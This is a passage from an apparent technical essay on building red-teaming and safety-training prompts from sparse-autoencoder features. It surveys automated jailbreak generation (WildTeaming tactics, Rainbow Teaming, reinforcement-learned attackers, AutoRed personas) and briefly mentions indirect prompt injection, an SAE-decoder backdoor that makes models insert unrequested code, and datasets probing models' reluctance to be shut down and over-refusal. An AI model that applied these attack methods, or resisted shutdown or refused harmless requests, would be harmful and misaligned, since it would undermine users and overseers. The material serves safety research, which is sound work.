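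The disadvantage is that the anchor corpus has its own gaps. The people who attacked Anthropic's models for HH-RLHF could write only about the harms they thought of in 2022. If a newer kind of fraud does not appear in the corpus, its feature is not "missing" under this definition, however relevant the judge finds it. The main reason to use features is to cover rare situations, so for red teaming I would start from the Qwen Team's definition and accept that some targets will be unreachable.

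The firing threshold also works differently in the two methods. In *Qwen-Scope*, a higher threshold can only lengthen the list of missing features, because fewer targets count as covered. In FAC Synthesis, a higher threshold removes features from both sides of the comparison. Li and colleagues found fewer missing features at higher thresholds, so a short list from their method may just mean that the threshold was strict.

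### Writing the direct request

Once a target is chosen, a generator model turns its description into a prompt. The Qwen Team write this as

$$x_f^{\text{van}} \sim G_{\text{van}}(e_f)$$

where $e_f$ is the description, $G_{\text{van}}$ is the generator and $x_f^{\text{van}}$ is the direct request, which the team call a vanilla prompt. The symbol $\sim$ means that the generator samples a text, so the same description can produce different requests. The team followed the recipe behind WildJailbreak and used GPT-4 to write the prompts.

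The feature for cheating in exams, number 17612 in Li and colleagues' dictionary, is an example of what the generator has to work with. Its ten strongest passages include fragments about using a phone in the middle of a test, needing help with cheating and not getting caught. Two of the ten are identical fragments about several users editing the same content, which has no obvious connection with exams. GPT-4o mini described the feature as the user's intention to cheat on tests or exams, which leaves out the editing fragment.

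This description is unusually easy to use because it already includes an intention. Many descriptions name only a subject, such as "exams and phones", so the generator has to choose who is asking and why. The request could come from a pupil who wants to hide a phone, a teacher who wants to find one, or a parent asking whether phones are allowed. All three fit the description, but only the pupil's request is a plausible red-teaming prompt.

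The direct request fixes what is being asked before any rewriting begins. The Qwen Team's rewriting model produces adversarial variants from this request, not from the description, so every variant should ask for the same thing. If it wrote each variant from the description, one might be about the pupil and another about the teacher. If a model being tested then refused the first and answered the second, the researchers would learn nothing about its sensitivity to form.

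The direct request also gives researchers something to compare the variants with. A request inside a long piece of fiction can be hard to classify, but it is easier to judge whether it still asks for the same thing as one plain sentence. The team say they may filter out rewrites that changed the meaning or the risk category. However, every variant inherits the faults of the direct request, so if GPT-4 misunderstood the feature description, all five variants will repeat the mistake.

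Li and colleagues do not write direct requests and variants separately. Their generator takes the description and the example passages and writes prompts of 5 to 60 words in a casual tone, with slang and small grammatical mistakes if they seem natural. One of its prompts for the exam feature asks how people cheat on tests without getting into trouble, then asks for help writing a story about it. By the Qwen Team's standards, this is close to an adversarial variant, because part of the request is framed as fiction.

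The instructions may be part of the cause. They require overt, unambiguous toxicity, but a few lines later call for content that "implicitly" reflects the harmful intent. A generator can hardly do both. This probably matters little for toxicity detection, since the classifier has to recognise both plain and disguised requests. In a red-teaming set, however, the conflict would make it harder to tell whether a model fails on the plain request or only on the disguised one.

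Giving the generator passages has a clear advantage, though. They would give it a chance to notice the idiom behind the feature described only as "belt". *Qwen-Scope*'s formula includes only the description, so its prompts depend more heavily on the explainer.

### Labels and answers

The Qwen Team first give each prompt $x$ a label $z$, which is either harmful or benign. A response model then writes the answer $y$ from the prompt and the label:

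$$y \sim G_{\text{resp}}(x, z)$$

A harmful prompt gets a refusal, with a safe alternative where appropriate, and a benign one gets normal help. GPT-3.5 generated most of the answers.

The label depends on the risk category of both the feature and the finished prompt, because the feature alone is often not enough to determine it. For example, two requests based on the exam feature could get different labels.

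| Direct request | Label | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| A pupil asks how to use a phone during a test without the teacher noticing | Harmful | Declines and offers to help the pupil prepare for the test |
| A teacher asks where pupils tend to hide phones during tests | Benign | Describes common hiding places and suggests some precautions |

Both requests could easily activate the feature, and a model trained only on the pupil's request might refuse the teacher's too. The Qwen Team say they aim to sharpen the boundary between harmful and benign requests, and they keep the training mixture balanced between the two.

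A wrong label can do more harm than a prompt that fails to activate its feature. The feature check removes the failed prompt, but it cannot detect a wrong label, because a prompt activates the same features regardless of its label. If the teacher's question is labeled "harmful", the response model will write a refusal and the trained model will learn from it. Variants with the same intent would normally keep the same label, so one mistake can become several training examples. *Qwen-Scope* reports no error rate for its labels.

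Some labels also depend more on a developer's policy than on facts. One company may want its model to refuse any question about cheating in exams, while another may see no harm in a general answer. With only two labels, someone has to choose between these policies. The choice matters a little less because a refusal includes a safe alternative, so the model can decline to help deceive the teacher and still help with the exam.

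Li and colleagues train a classifier for toxicity detection, so their generated queries need no answers. Their instructions label every generated query 1, meaning toxic, and the harmless examples come from the original training data. A developer who copied these instructions for safety fine-tuning would get only prompts that call for a refusal. Without harmless prompts from another source, the fine-tuned model would probably refuse harmless requests more often.

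### Writing prompts in two rounds

Text written from a feature's description often fails to activate the feature on the first attempt. Li and colleagues therefore use the activations from a first round of attempts to guide a second.

In the first round, the generator writes a few candidates for a missing feature. The researchers run each candidate through the model and the SAE and record the feature's highest activation at any token. They skip the text at the start of the chat format, which is the same for every prompt. They then pick the candidates with the highest and lowest activations.

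In the second round, the generator receives the feature's description and both texts as examples, then writes new candidates. The researchers keep the candidates that activate the feature above a threshold (0 by default), rank them by activation strength, and add the highest-ranked to the dataset.

Suppose the first round for the exam feature produces two prompts. A request about reading a phone under the desk has an activation of 5, and a question about whether copying homework is dishonest has an activation of 0.2. Both fit the phrase "academic dishonesty", but the difference in activation suggests that the feature responds to secrecy during a test, which the phrase alone does not convey. A generator that receives the pair can write more requests like the first.

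The method needs at least one candidate in the first round to activate the feature. If every candidate has an activation of zero, the "strong" example is no better than the "weak" one, and the pair may mislead the generator.

Li and colleagues compared this procedure with a single round for each of their tasks. The table shows the percentage of missing features that fired on at least one generated example, with a threshold of 0. The last two tasks concern a model's tendency to agree with the user and its resistance to being shut down.

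| Task | Missing features | One round | Two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity detection | 214 | 69.6% | 81.8% |
| Reward modelling | 312 | 76.6% | 87.8% |
| Instruction following | 2,004 | 85.2% | 91.4% |
| Agreeing with the user | 5 | 60.0% | 80.0% |
| Reluctance to be shut down | 7 | 42.9% | 71.4% |

For toxicity detection, the second round reached 26 more features and left 39 of the 214 without an example. The large improvements in the last two rows amount to one and two additional features, respectively, so they add very little evidence.

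Many of the successes were weak activations. With a threshold of 1, coverage for toxicity detection fell to 41.1% for one round and 45.8% for two, a difference of only ten features. With a threshold of 2, it was 31.8% and 40.7%. Two rounds had higher coverage at both thresholds, but they give the generator more attempts as well as better instructions. Unless the single round had the same number of attempts, some of the improvement may come from the extra attempts.

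Researchers can repeat the search after training. Li and colleagues did this once for toxicity detection and found 113 missing features in the trained model. The new data activated 63.7% of them, compared with 81.8% in the original experiment. The rate may have fallen because the features left over after the first search are harder to write examples for.

The paper also gives a theoretical argument for the pairs. It concerns the gap between a model's average loss on $n$ synthetic examples and its expected loss on all the text that the generator might have written. The expected size of this gap has an upper bound:

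$$\text{expected gap} \le \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2 H}{n}} + \frac{cH}{n}$$

$H$ is the entropy of the synthetic dataset, which measures how unpredictable its contents are, and $\sigma^2$ and $c$ describe how much the loss varies. A pair of examples narrows what the generator writes, which should lower $H$ and therefore the bound.

I don't find this argument for the method very convincing. If the examples are independent, as Li and colleagues assume, $H$ grows in proportion to $n$, so the two cancel out and the bound does not improve with more data. The bound is also lowest when all the prompts are identical, because such a dataset has the lowest possible entropy. A low bound therefore doesn't show that a red-teaming set is good, and the coverage results are better evidence for writing in two rounds.

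A generator that receives only one strong example, such as the phone under the desk, may write ten close imitations of it. This matters less if a developer needs only one or two prompts per feature. For larger numbers, it would be sensible to use several different strong examples.

### Temperature and choice of generator

Temperature controls how much chance affects a model's choice of the next token. At a low temperature the model nearly always picks the most probable token, and raising the temperature makes it pick less probable ones more often. Li and colleagues tested five temperatures with two generators, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-4o mini. The table shows the AUPRC of toxicity classifiers trained on the resulting data.

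| Temperature | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 46.7% | 44.9% |
| 0.6 | 47.8% | 44.9% |
| 0.8 | 49.1% | 44.9% |
| 1.0 | 47.7% | 45.0% |
| 1.2 | 46.4% | 44.6% |

Llama did best at a temperature of 0.8. Li and colleagues suggest that a lower temperature explores too little of what a feature covers, while a higher one introduces irrelevant content. Temperature made almost no difference for GPT-4o mini, whose scores all lie within half a point of each other. So 0.8 is a reasonable setting for this Llama model, but not a general rule.

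The scores are much lower than the 62.6% the method reached elsewhere, because these experiments trained only the final classification layer. Since the scores measure the trained classifier, they do not show which temperature produces the largest share of prompts that activate their features.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, beat GPT-4o mini as a generator at every temperature. Li and colleagues attribute this to using the same model as both the generator and the model being trained, but another of their experiments makes this explanation less likely. They combined three feature sources, three generators and three models to train, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Llama was the most reliable generator across these combinations, including those that trained a different model. Llama may follow this kind of instruction well, or GPT-4o mini may write milder text when asked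 for toxic queries.

The Qwen Team's results depended less on the generator. When the team repeated the work using Google's Gemini-3-Flash to write both the prompts and the answers, the results were very close to those with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. All three are capable commercial models, so the comparison does not show whether a small open model would do as well.

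## How is a direct request rewritten into adversarial variants?

The Qwen Team pass each direct request to a rewriting model, which produces one or more adversarial variants:

$$x_{f,k}^{\text{adv}} \sim G_{\text{adv}}(x_f^{\text{van}}, \eta_k)$$

Here $x_f^{\text{van}}$ is the direct request for feature $f$, $G_{\text{adv}}$ is the rewriter, and $\eta_k$ is the $k$-th attack style. If the direct request is a pupil's question about using a phone unnoticed during a test, a role-play variant might cast the model as an older pupil who gives advice, and a fictional variant might ask for a scene in a school novel. Both ask for the same information. The rewriter receives neither the feature nor its description, so it may replace the words that activated the feature.

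*Qwen-Scope* doesn't name the styles or say how many there are, but its training experiment suggests a rough limit. The experiment used 4,000 synthetic examples and had at least 378 target features, so an even split would give each feature about ten prompts at most, including the direct request. WildJailbreak is the best guide to the styles because *Qwen-Scope* closely follows its recipe.

Feature coverage can't supply the missing information. One prompt is enough to cover a target feature, so a set in which every variant is a role play can score as high as one with fifty styles. The team searches systematically for missing subjects, but it will notice a missing style only if the dictionary contains a target for it.

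### Collecting styles from real conversations

A handwritten list of styles, such as the nine prompt formats from Kumar and colleagues, contains only tricks its writers already know. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* (Jiang, Rao and colleagues, 2024) took its styles from chatbot users instead. Its method, WildTeaming, produced WildJailbreak, which influenced the prompts that the Qwen Team wrote in 2026.

The team started with two public collections of chatbot conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. They took the single-turn conversations that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged, ran the prompts through a model with light safety training, and kept the roughly 16,850 that produced a harmful answer. The researchers read about 200 of these and defined 35 attack styles, which they call "tactics". GPT-4 then extracted the plain request from each prompt in the full set, matched passages to known tactics, and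 proposed and defined new ones. Because the same tactic can appear under very different names, the team grouped the tactics by the similarity of their definitions.

The users' prompts contained 105,438 uses of tactics, which fall into 5,688 groups. The common tactics involve writing style, syntax, formatting, genre or an invented context. Some, such as adding a disclaimer or making the request humorous, had not been systematically documented before. The table compares the users' prompts with three other sources.

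| Source | Prompts | Tactics per prompt | Distinct tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot users | 16,854 | 6.26 | 5,688 |
| DAN, a collection of jailbreak templates | 666 | 6.57 | 510 |
| PAIR, in which a model repeatedly edits its attacks | 400 | 4.64 | 162 |
| Sample from HH-RLHF | 500 | 1.77 | 66 |

The last column favours the users because there are many more of their prompts. Tactics per prompt is a fairer comparison, and the DAN templates are slightly ahead on that measure. HH-RLHF is far behind on both measures. Li and colleagues used it as their anchor corpus for toxicity detection, so they can use it to identify missing subjects, but it contains few examples of disguised requests.

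The 5,688 groups are probably not a complete list of tactics. Jiang and colleagues found 2,526 groups in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 3,903 in WildChat. These add up to only 741 more than the combined total, so the two collections seem to share few tactics, and a third would probably add many more. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their two sources may not reflect everything users try. The grouping may also be too fine, counting several wordings of one tactic separately, in which case the real number of tactics would be much smaller.

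WildTeaming samples several tactics and instructs a language model to apply them all to a direct request. Two classifiers then discard results that have drifted off topic or are no longer risky. Combining tactics produces a lot of variety from a short list, since even the original 35 can form 6,545 different sets of three. The Qwen Team's $\eta_k$ could represent either a single style or a set of tactics.

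### Counting different successful attacks

Studies of jailbreaks usually report how many requests a method can get a model to answer. A method can do well on this measure by using the same trick every time. Jiang and colleagues therefore gave each method 30 attempts per request and recorded how often it found at least one, two, three, four or five different successful attacks. Their score is the average of the five rates:

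$$\text{ASR}_{30}^{\times 5} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\text{ASR}_{30}^{@i}$$

Two attacks count as different if their sentence embeddings have a similarity below 0.75. A sentence embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, so texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A method that always finds one successful attack and never a second scores (100 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 5 = 20%.

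AutoDAN, which evolves attacks from human-written jailbreaks, closely fit this pattern. Against Vicuna-7B, a small open chat model, it succeeded on 89% of 159 test requests but scored only 19% on the new measure. PAIR succeeded on 94% and scored 60%, while WildTeaming succeeded on 93% and scored 88%. Against a 2023 version of GPT-4, WildTeaming and PAIR had similar ordinary success rates (80% and 79%), but their scores for different attacks were 60% and 45%.

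This measure suits adversarial variants because it compares attacks built from the same request, so most of the difference between two variants comes from their form rather than their subject. An average distance over a whole dataset can be large just because the prompts cover many subjects.

### Why harmless prompts need adversarial forms too

WildJailbreak has about 262,000 pairs of prompts and answers across its four types. The examples in the table are based on the exam requests and do not come from the dataset.

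| Type | Pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, harmful | 50,050 | A pupil asks how to hide a phone during a test |
| Direct, harmless | 50,050 | A teacher asks where pupils tend to hide phones |
| Adversarial, harmful | 82,728 | The pupil's question inside a scene from a school novel |
| Adversarial, harmless | 78,706 | The teacher's question inside a similar scene |

GPT-4 wrote the direct requests, and the harmful ones cover 13 risk categories. WildTeaming then rewrote each harmful request using two to seven tactics, and rewrote the harmless ones in a similar way. Each adversarial harmful prompt has the same refusal that GPT-3.5 wrote for its direct request. Reusing the refusal saves work and keeps it focused on what the user really wants, although the refusal may ignore the story around the request.

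The fourth type, an innocent question in disguise, is useful because people also write stories, assign roles and set odd rules for ordinary purposes. If these frames appear only around harmful requests in the training data, a model can learn to refuse harmless requests that use them.

Jiang and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on general instructions and different parts of WildJailbreak. The model refused 2.8% of the harmless adversarial test prompts when it was trained on both harmful and harmless adversarial prompts, and 54.8% when the harmless ones were left out. Leaving them out lowered the attack success rate on harmful adversarial prompts only from 2.5% to 1.0%. The refusal rate for harmless direct requests barely changed (6.8% and 7.2%), so a developer who tested only direct requests would have missed the increase in refusals.

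Harmful prompts written from a feature therefore need harmless counterparts in the same styles. The Qwen Team's balanced training mixture doesn't guarantee an even split between harmful and harmless prompts within each style. If every role play is harmful and every harmless variant is a poem, a model can still tell them apart by style alone.

### A grid of risks and styles

Sampling styles at random leaves the pairing of subject and style to chance. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) avoids this with a grid of ten risk categories by ten attack styles. Each of the 100 cells holds one prompt, which an evolutionary search tries to replace with a more effective one.

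In each round, the search picks a random prompt from the grid and a different cell as its destination, favoring cells whose current prompts are weak. A language model rewrites the prompt for the destination's risk category and then for its style. For example, a role-play prompt about planning a crime might become a prompt about fraud with deliberate misspellings. If the result shares too many word sequences with the original, the search discards it. Otherwise, the target model answers it, and a judge model compares this answer with the answer to the prompt already in the cell. The prompt that produced the more harmful answer then fills the cell.

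After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the prompts in the grid succeeded against Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% succeeded against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. Each prompt was the best of roughly twenty candidates for its cell, so a newly written prompt would succeed less often. Moving prompts between cells led to a higher success rate than writing every prompt from scratch or rewriting prompts only within their own cells, which suggests that a trick for one subject often works for another after small changes.

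The grid is also the method's main measure of diversity, and it is easy to understand because each empty or weak cell identifies a specific combination. But it covers only the styles on the list, and the team had to write example rewrites by hand for each one. The search assigns a prompt to its cell before writing it, and no classifier checks whether the finished prompt has the intended style, so a prompt in the "role play" column may contain hardly any role play.

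The Qwen Team's formula also defines a grid, with one row per feature and one column per style. The dictionary supplies the features, but someone still has to supply the styles. A full search would also be much larger. With 378 features, ten styles and twenty candidates per cell, it would involve 75,600 candidates, each requiring an answer from the target model and a comparison by the judge. The Qwen Team's rewriter uses far less compute because it doesn't query the target model, but it also doesn't test whether its variants work.

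### Mode collapse

Reinforcement learning can train a model to write effective attacks. When the attacker's prompt gets a harmful answer from the target, the attacker receives a reward and becomes more likely to write similar prompts. If the reward depends only on success, repeating a successful prompt earns as much as finding a new one. The attacker then often ends up writing nearly the same prompt every time, a problem researchers call mode collapse.

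In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI measured the problem by attacking GPT-4 Turbo. The table gives averages over ten attempts per goal. Both diversity scores are based on embedding similarity, and higher scores mean more varied attacks.

| How the attacker works | Diversity | Style diversity | Success rate |
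|---|---|---|---|
| One example in its instructions, no training | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1% |
| Reward for success only | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% |
| Penalty for repeating earlier attacks | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69% |
| Separate goals, training on single attempts | 0.11 | 0.31 | 89% |
| Separate goals, training on five attempts | 0.15 | 0.38 | 86% |
| The same, with a reward for new styles | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% |

In the first two rows, the untrained attacker wrote varied prompts that almost never worked, while the attacker rewarded only for success wrote prompts with almost no variety. The team's own methods, in the last three rows, balance success and variety better, but their results varied considerably between training runs. For instance, the 79% has a margin of 13 points, so its difference from the 86% may be due to chance.

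The method has two parts. First, a language model produces a varied list of goals, either from a few examples or by rewriting an existing dataset, and gives each goal a criterion for success. These goals don't have to work as attacks. The attacker then learns to achieve them, with up to five attempts per goal during training. It is given its earlier attempts and receives a higher reward if the new one is different.

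The difference should be one of style, because the goal stays the same. The team therefore remove the part of each embedding that concerns the goal. If $\phi(p)$ is the embedding of attack $p$, and the matrix $P$ projects an embedding onto the directions that the goals span, the style part and the reward for attempt $T$ are

$$\phi_{\text{style}}(p) = \phi(p) - \phi(p)P, \qquad R_{\text{div}} = 1 - \max_{t<T}\,\text{sim}\big(\phi_{\text{style}}(p_t),\, \phi_{\text{style}}(p_T)\big)$$

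where sim is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction and 0 for embeddings at right angles. Suppose an embedding has three numbers and the first represents the goal. A role play about cheating in exams has the embedding (4, 1, 0), and a poem about the same thing has (4, 0, 1). Their cosine similarity is 16/17, or 0.94, so they look almost identical. Without the first number, they become (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and their similarity is 0. The poem now earns the full reward for being different.

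The full reward multiplies this term by three others, which reward success, similarity to an example of the goal, and short attacks. The similarity term applies only to the first attempt, and the diversity term only to later ones. Because the terms multiply, a high score on one can't make up for failure on another. The team added the length term after finding that the attacker could raise its diversity score by adding arbitrary text, which is a general weakness of measures based on embeddings. For example, the attacks in the third row of the table looked fairly uniform to the researchers despite a seemingly high score.

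A more serious problem is that the attacker mostly learned to get something unsafe out of GPT-4 Turbo, regardless of the goal. The success rates in the table count any answer that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged as unsafe, whatever its subject. When the researchers counted only answers that met the specific goal, success fell to 15% for training on single attempts and 3% for both versions with five attempts. An attacker that did this with a feature's direct request would produce varied and effective prompts about the wrong subject.

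The results were better on the team's other task, indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or other text that the model reads for a user. Only achieving the specific goal counted as success, and the attacker rewarded for new styles did so in 35% of attempts. Separating goals from attacks therefore seems to work best when the attacker has no easier way to earn its reward.

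### Trading success for variety

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue that maximising a harm score is part of the problem. A classifier might give one answer 0.96 and another 0.83, but this difference means little if both are clearly unsafe. An attacker rewarded for the highest score will still give up variety to gain it. In their method, *DiveR-CT*, from May 2024, attacks only have to reach a set level of harm on average. While they do, the pressure to be more harmful eases and the attacker can focus on varying its attacks. If the average falls below that level, the pressure automatically increases.

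DiveR-CT also changes the attacker's novelty reward. An earlier method, CRT, uses a new prompt's average similarity to all previous prompts, which becomes worse at detecting repetition as the history grows. Suppose an unusual prompt has a similarity of 0.1 to each of 1,000 earlier prompts. If the attacker writes it sixteen times and then tries it again, its average similarity to the history is still only 0.11, so there is almost no penalty for repeating it. DiveR-CT compares a new prompt with only its 16 nearest neighbours. After sixteen copies, those neighbours are all identical to it, so the similarity is 1 and the attacker needs a different prompt to earn the novelty reward.

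At the same success rate of 87%, CRT scored 0.57 and DiveR-CT scored 0.75 on a diversity measure based on word overlap. With a reward for success alone, the score was 0.04. Lowering the required level of harm reduced DiveR-CT's success rate to 69% and raised its diversity score to 0.83. Lowering it further reduced the success rate to 49% but added almost no diversity by this measure, with a score of 0.84.

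This experiment targeted a version of GPT-2, a very weak model, so the exact figures may not carry over to current models. Zhao, Xu and colleagues also attacked two Llama chat models and again found more variety than with CRT. They then rescored the main experiment's prompts with a classifier that the attacker had not trained against. The attacker rewarded only for success had a much lower success rate under this classifier, so it had partly learned to exploit the first one.

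The Qwen Team avoid this kind of collapse because they do not train their rewriter to succeed. The feature and the style index also make it vary its subject and form, although it may still repeat itself within one style. However, nothing selects for effective variants, because the feature check does not test whether Qwen3-8B would comply. The untrained attacker's 1% in OpenAI's experiment shows that varied prompts can be very weak. Such prompts may still be useful for training, but a developer building a test set would probably want to select the successful ones. This would bring back some of the trade-off, since a few styles that work on the current model could soon make up most of the set.

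### Personas instead of requests

The methods above all begin with a request or a goal. Diao, Mou and colleagues (2025) object in *AutoRed* that rewritten prompts stay close in meaning to the original requests. They start instead from personas, short descriptions of people such as a pharmacist or an engineer. An attack model, Mistral Large 2, writes a request from the persona's point of view.

AutoRed first tested a small batch of these requests on six small open models and gave each request one point for every model that answered harmfully. It then trained another model, the verifier, to predict this score from the text alone, so that later requests didn't have to be run on all six models. Prompts with a predicted score of 6 form AutoRed-Hard (820 prompts), and those with a predicted score of 5 form AutoRed-Medium (6,342 prompts). The attack model rewrites low-scoring prompts, and the verifier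 scores them again. One round with Mistral Large on 50,000 prompts that had scored 0 produced only 618 (1.2%) that scored 5 or 6.

The average difference between the embeddings of two prompts was 0.83 for AutoRed-Hard and 0.67 for the best competing method. AutoRed-Hard also got harmful answers from GPT-4o for 82% of its prompts and from Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 44%, while four human-written sets scored below 4% on both models. This comparison favors AutoRed because the verifier had selected its prompts for success, and the human-written prompts were not selected this way. The diversity score also combines differences in subject and style, so a method that rewrites a fixed list of requests can hardly match the range of subjects that come from many professions.

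It is also unclear how many of the prompts are harmful. When Diao and colleagues asked models whether the AutoRed-Hard prompts could lead to unsafe answers, GPT-4o flagged 70% of them and Llama 3 70B only 16%. The team conclude that the prompts hide their intent well, but some may be ordinary professional questions about a sensitive subject. About 96% of the personas behind the successful prompts had a neutral or positive attitude, which would fit either explanation. If a model learned to refuse such professional questions, its ASR would fall, but pharmacists and engineers would get less help.

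Personas could still be useful for prompts written from features. If a description such as "exams and phones" leaves open who is asking, a generator could write a different request for each of several personas. The requests would then cover the same subject from different speakers before the rewriter added any attack style.

### Attacks over several messages

Each of these methods produces single-prompt attacks. Even the five attempts in OpenAI's training are separate attacks, not steps in one conversation. Real users can spread a request over several messages, starting with harmless questions and approaching the subject gradually. Zhao, Xu and colleagues list the focus on single prompts as a limitation of DiveR-CT and cite research suggesting that longer conversations may make models more vulnerable.

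The Qwen Team's formula also returns one text per style, so a conversation would not fit into it easily. A user's next message depends on the model's last answer, so a rewriter can't write the whole attack in advance unless it also writes the answers. The feature check would also be harder, because if no single message expresses the intent, the target feature may not fire on any of them, and the researchers would have to run the whole conversation through the model. They would also need to decide when the model should start refusing, since refusing the first harmless question would be over-refusal.

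### The risk of publishing the prompts

A published set of adversarial variants can help attackers as well as developers. Such prompts can also work on models other than those used to select them. AutoRed's prompts were selected using six small open models and still succeeded against GPT-4o. A set written from missing features carries a more specific risk, because it shows attackers where the gaps in the safety data are and gives them ways to ask about them. The added danger is probably smaller for an open model such as Qwen3-8B, because anyone with the weights can also fine-tune the model to stop refusing.

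Jiang and colleagues planned to release WildJailbreak behind a content warning and an agreement that limits it to researchers with a valid reason. They judge that the benefit to safety research far outweighs the added risk. Diao and colleagues recommend controlled access to their method but also say they will open-source their datasets, which is hard to reconcile with that recommendation.

The Qwen Team acknowledges that interpretability research does not yet provide sufficient safeguards against misuse. Its terms prohibit using the tools to generate and spread harmful content, including violent and discriminatory material, and anyone who breaks the terms loses the right to use the tools. This statement covers the whole release, with no specific mention of the safety prompts. The terms can deter a company with a reputation to protect, but not an anonymous user who has already downloaded the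 SAEs.

Publishing a set of variants also makes it less useful for testing. Diao and colleagues note that public prompts may end up in the training data of later models, which can then refuse those prompts without being any safer on new ones. A developer who plans to test with the variants should therefore keep some of them private, even if misuse is not a concern.

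## How is a prompt checked against its feature and its intent?

The generator can write a prompt that doesn't activate its target feature, so the feature check keeps a prompt only if that feature fires on it. The rewriter can change what a request asks for, so the intent check has a person or a model compare the variant with its direct request and decide whether both still ask for the same thing and belong to the same risk category. In *Qwen-Scope*, the Qwen Team require every prompt to pass the feature check, but write only that adversarial rewrites "may also be filtered" for meaning and risk category beforehand, and don't describe how.

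### When the checks disagree

The table shows four possible rewrites of a pupil's question about using a phone unnoticed during a test.

| | Still asks for the same thing | Asks for something else |
|---|---|---|
| **Feature fires** | A scene from a school novel in which an older pupil explains how to hide the phone | A scene in which a teacher finds a phone and the pupil apologises |
| **Feature does not fire** | The same question with made-up words for "phone" and "test" | A request for a revision timetable |

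The feature check alone keeps both scenes. The apology scene has a phone, a test and a secret, so it may well activate the exam feature, but it no longer contains a request for instructions. If it keeps the label "harmful" from the direct request, the model in training learns to refuse a harmless piece of fiction. Drift from benign to harmful is worse for safety. If the rewriter turns a teacher's question about hiding places into the pupil's question and the label "benign" stays, the model learns to help the pupil cheat.

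Relabeling each finished prompt would prevent both errors. The Qwen Team's labels depend partly on the finished prompt, so the apology scene could still enter their data as a harmless example. WildJailbreak reuses the refusal from the direct request, so an intent check matters more there.

The question in made-up words is a valid variant, and a model that answers it has failed, but the feature check rejects it. The rejection adds no wrong example to the training data, but it means the model never sees this kind of disguise. This gap wouldn't show in the 99.74% coverage that the Qwen Team report, because the direct request alone keeps the feature covered.

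A prompt has to pass both checks, so their order affects only how much compute they use. The Qwen Team put the intent check first. The feature check takes one pass of an 8-billion-parameter model over a short text, so running it first could save calls to a larger judge model. But a team that wants to know how often the checks disagree has to run both on every prompt.

### What it takes to pass the feature check

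A prompt passes the feature check if its target feature activates above zero at any token. This rule worked well in a separate experiment, where the Qwen Team classified a text as toxic if any of a few selected features fired anywhere in it. For English, the best version had an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) above 0.90. But they had selected those features by comparing how often each one fired on 2,000 toxic and 2,000 clean texts. They select the targets for safety prompts by description, so it's less certain that a target fires because of the concept described.

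Weak activations are the least reliable. For each of four features, Templeton and colleagues had a language model rate how well the text behind roughly 1,000 activations matched the feature's description. The text matched well when the activation was strong and less well as it weakened. Their feature for the Golden Gate Bridge seemed to fire weakly on other San Francisco landmarks. A variant of the exam question might likewise pass on a weak activation because it mentions a classroom.

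Adversarial variants also have more chances to pass by accident because they are longer. If $k$ is 50, the average feature in the Qwen3-8B dictionary is active at about one token in 1,300. If these activations were independent of one another and of the subject, the feature would fire on about 1% of 15-token requests and 20% of 300-token stories. Missing features are much rarer than average in safety data, so accidental passes are mostly a concern for targets that the seed set already covers.

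A stricter check could require the variant to activate the feature at least half as strongly as the direct request does. It could also count only the tokens that contain the request and ignore the story around them. With either rule, fewer variants would pass by accident, but the check would also reject more of the sound ones.

Someone can also tamper with the SAE itself. In *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) made models insert unrequested code into their answers by changing only the SAE's decoder. The same features still fired on any given activation.

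### How reliably can researchers check intent?

A common automatic method accepts a rewrite if the similarity between its sentence embedding and the original's exceeds a threshold. Another checks whether the two texts entail each other, meaning that each must be true whenever the other is. If they do, they should mean the same thing. *D-Judge* (2026) presents a defence that rewrites a model's answers during a conversation and should preserve their useful information. It compares both automatic methods with human judgements. Annotators read a prompt with its original and rewritten answers, then judged whether both answers gave the same amount of actionable information.

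The entailment check matched the annotators' judgments better than an embedding check with a threshold of 0.8. The entailment check's precision was 90.0%, so by the annotators' standard, about one in ten of the rewrites it accepted no longer made the original request.

The rate for prompts could easily be higher. An answer consists mostly of statements, which can entail one another, whereas a question states very little. A fictional frame also adds characters and events that the direct request doesn't imply, so a strict test for entailment in both directions would reject nearly every good variant. Embeddings have a related problem, because a long story can outweigh the one sentence that contains the request. It would be better to have a model extract the plain request from the variant first, as GPT-4 did for WildTeaming, and then compare it with the direct request.

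*Beyond Fixed and Dynamic Prompts* (2025) tests intent with a multiple-choice question. The paper's jailbreak templates spread a harmful request over several parts of a longer text. GPT-4o reads the result and picks the original request from a list of 22, one for each harm category. It was right 86.59% of the time on what the paper calls 20 instances. Twenty single answers can't give that percentage, but 381 correct answers out of 440 can, which would fit 20 templates each tested with all 22 requests.

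Random guessing would be right less than 5% of the time, so the templates clearly preserve some information about the intent. But a judge that chooses among 22 different kinds of harm only has to recognise the subject. It would probably still pick the request about cheating for the scene with the apologetic pupil, since nothing else on the list is about exams. A harder and more useful test would include near misses, such as the teacher's question and a question about why pupils cheat. The score also counts it as an error if the template preserves the intent but GPT-4o fails to recognise it, which is most likely with well-disguised requests.

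A human audit of a random sample is the best way to estimate the error rate of an automatic check. If people read 200 accepted variants and find 20 that have changed, the true rate is probably between 6% and 15%. The sample should include enough variants of each attack style, since a check that works on role play may fail on poems.

### Do features survive rewording?

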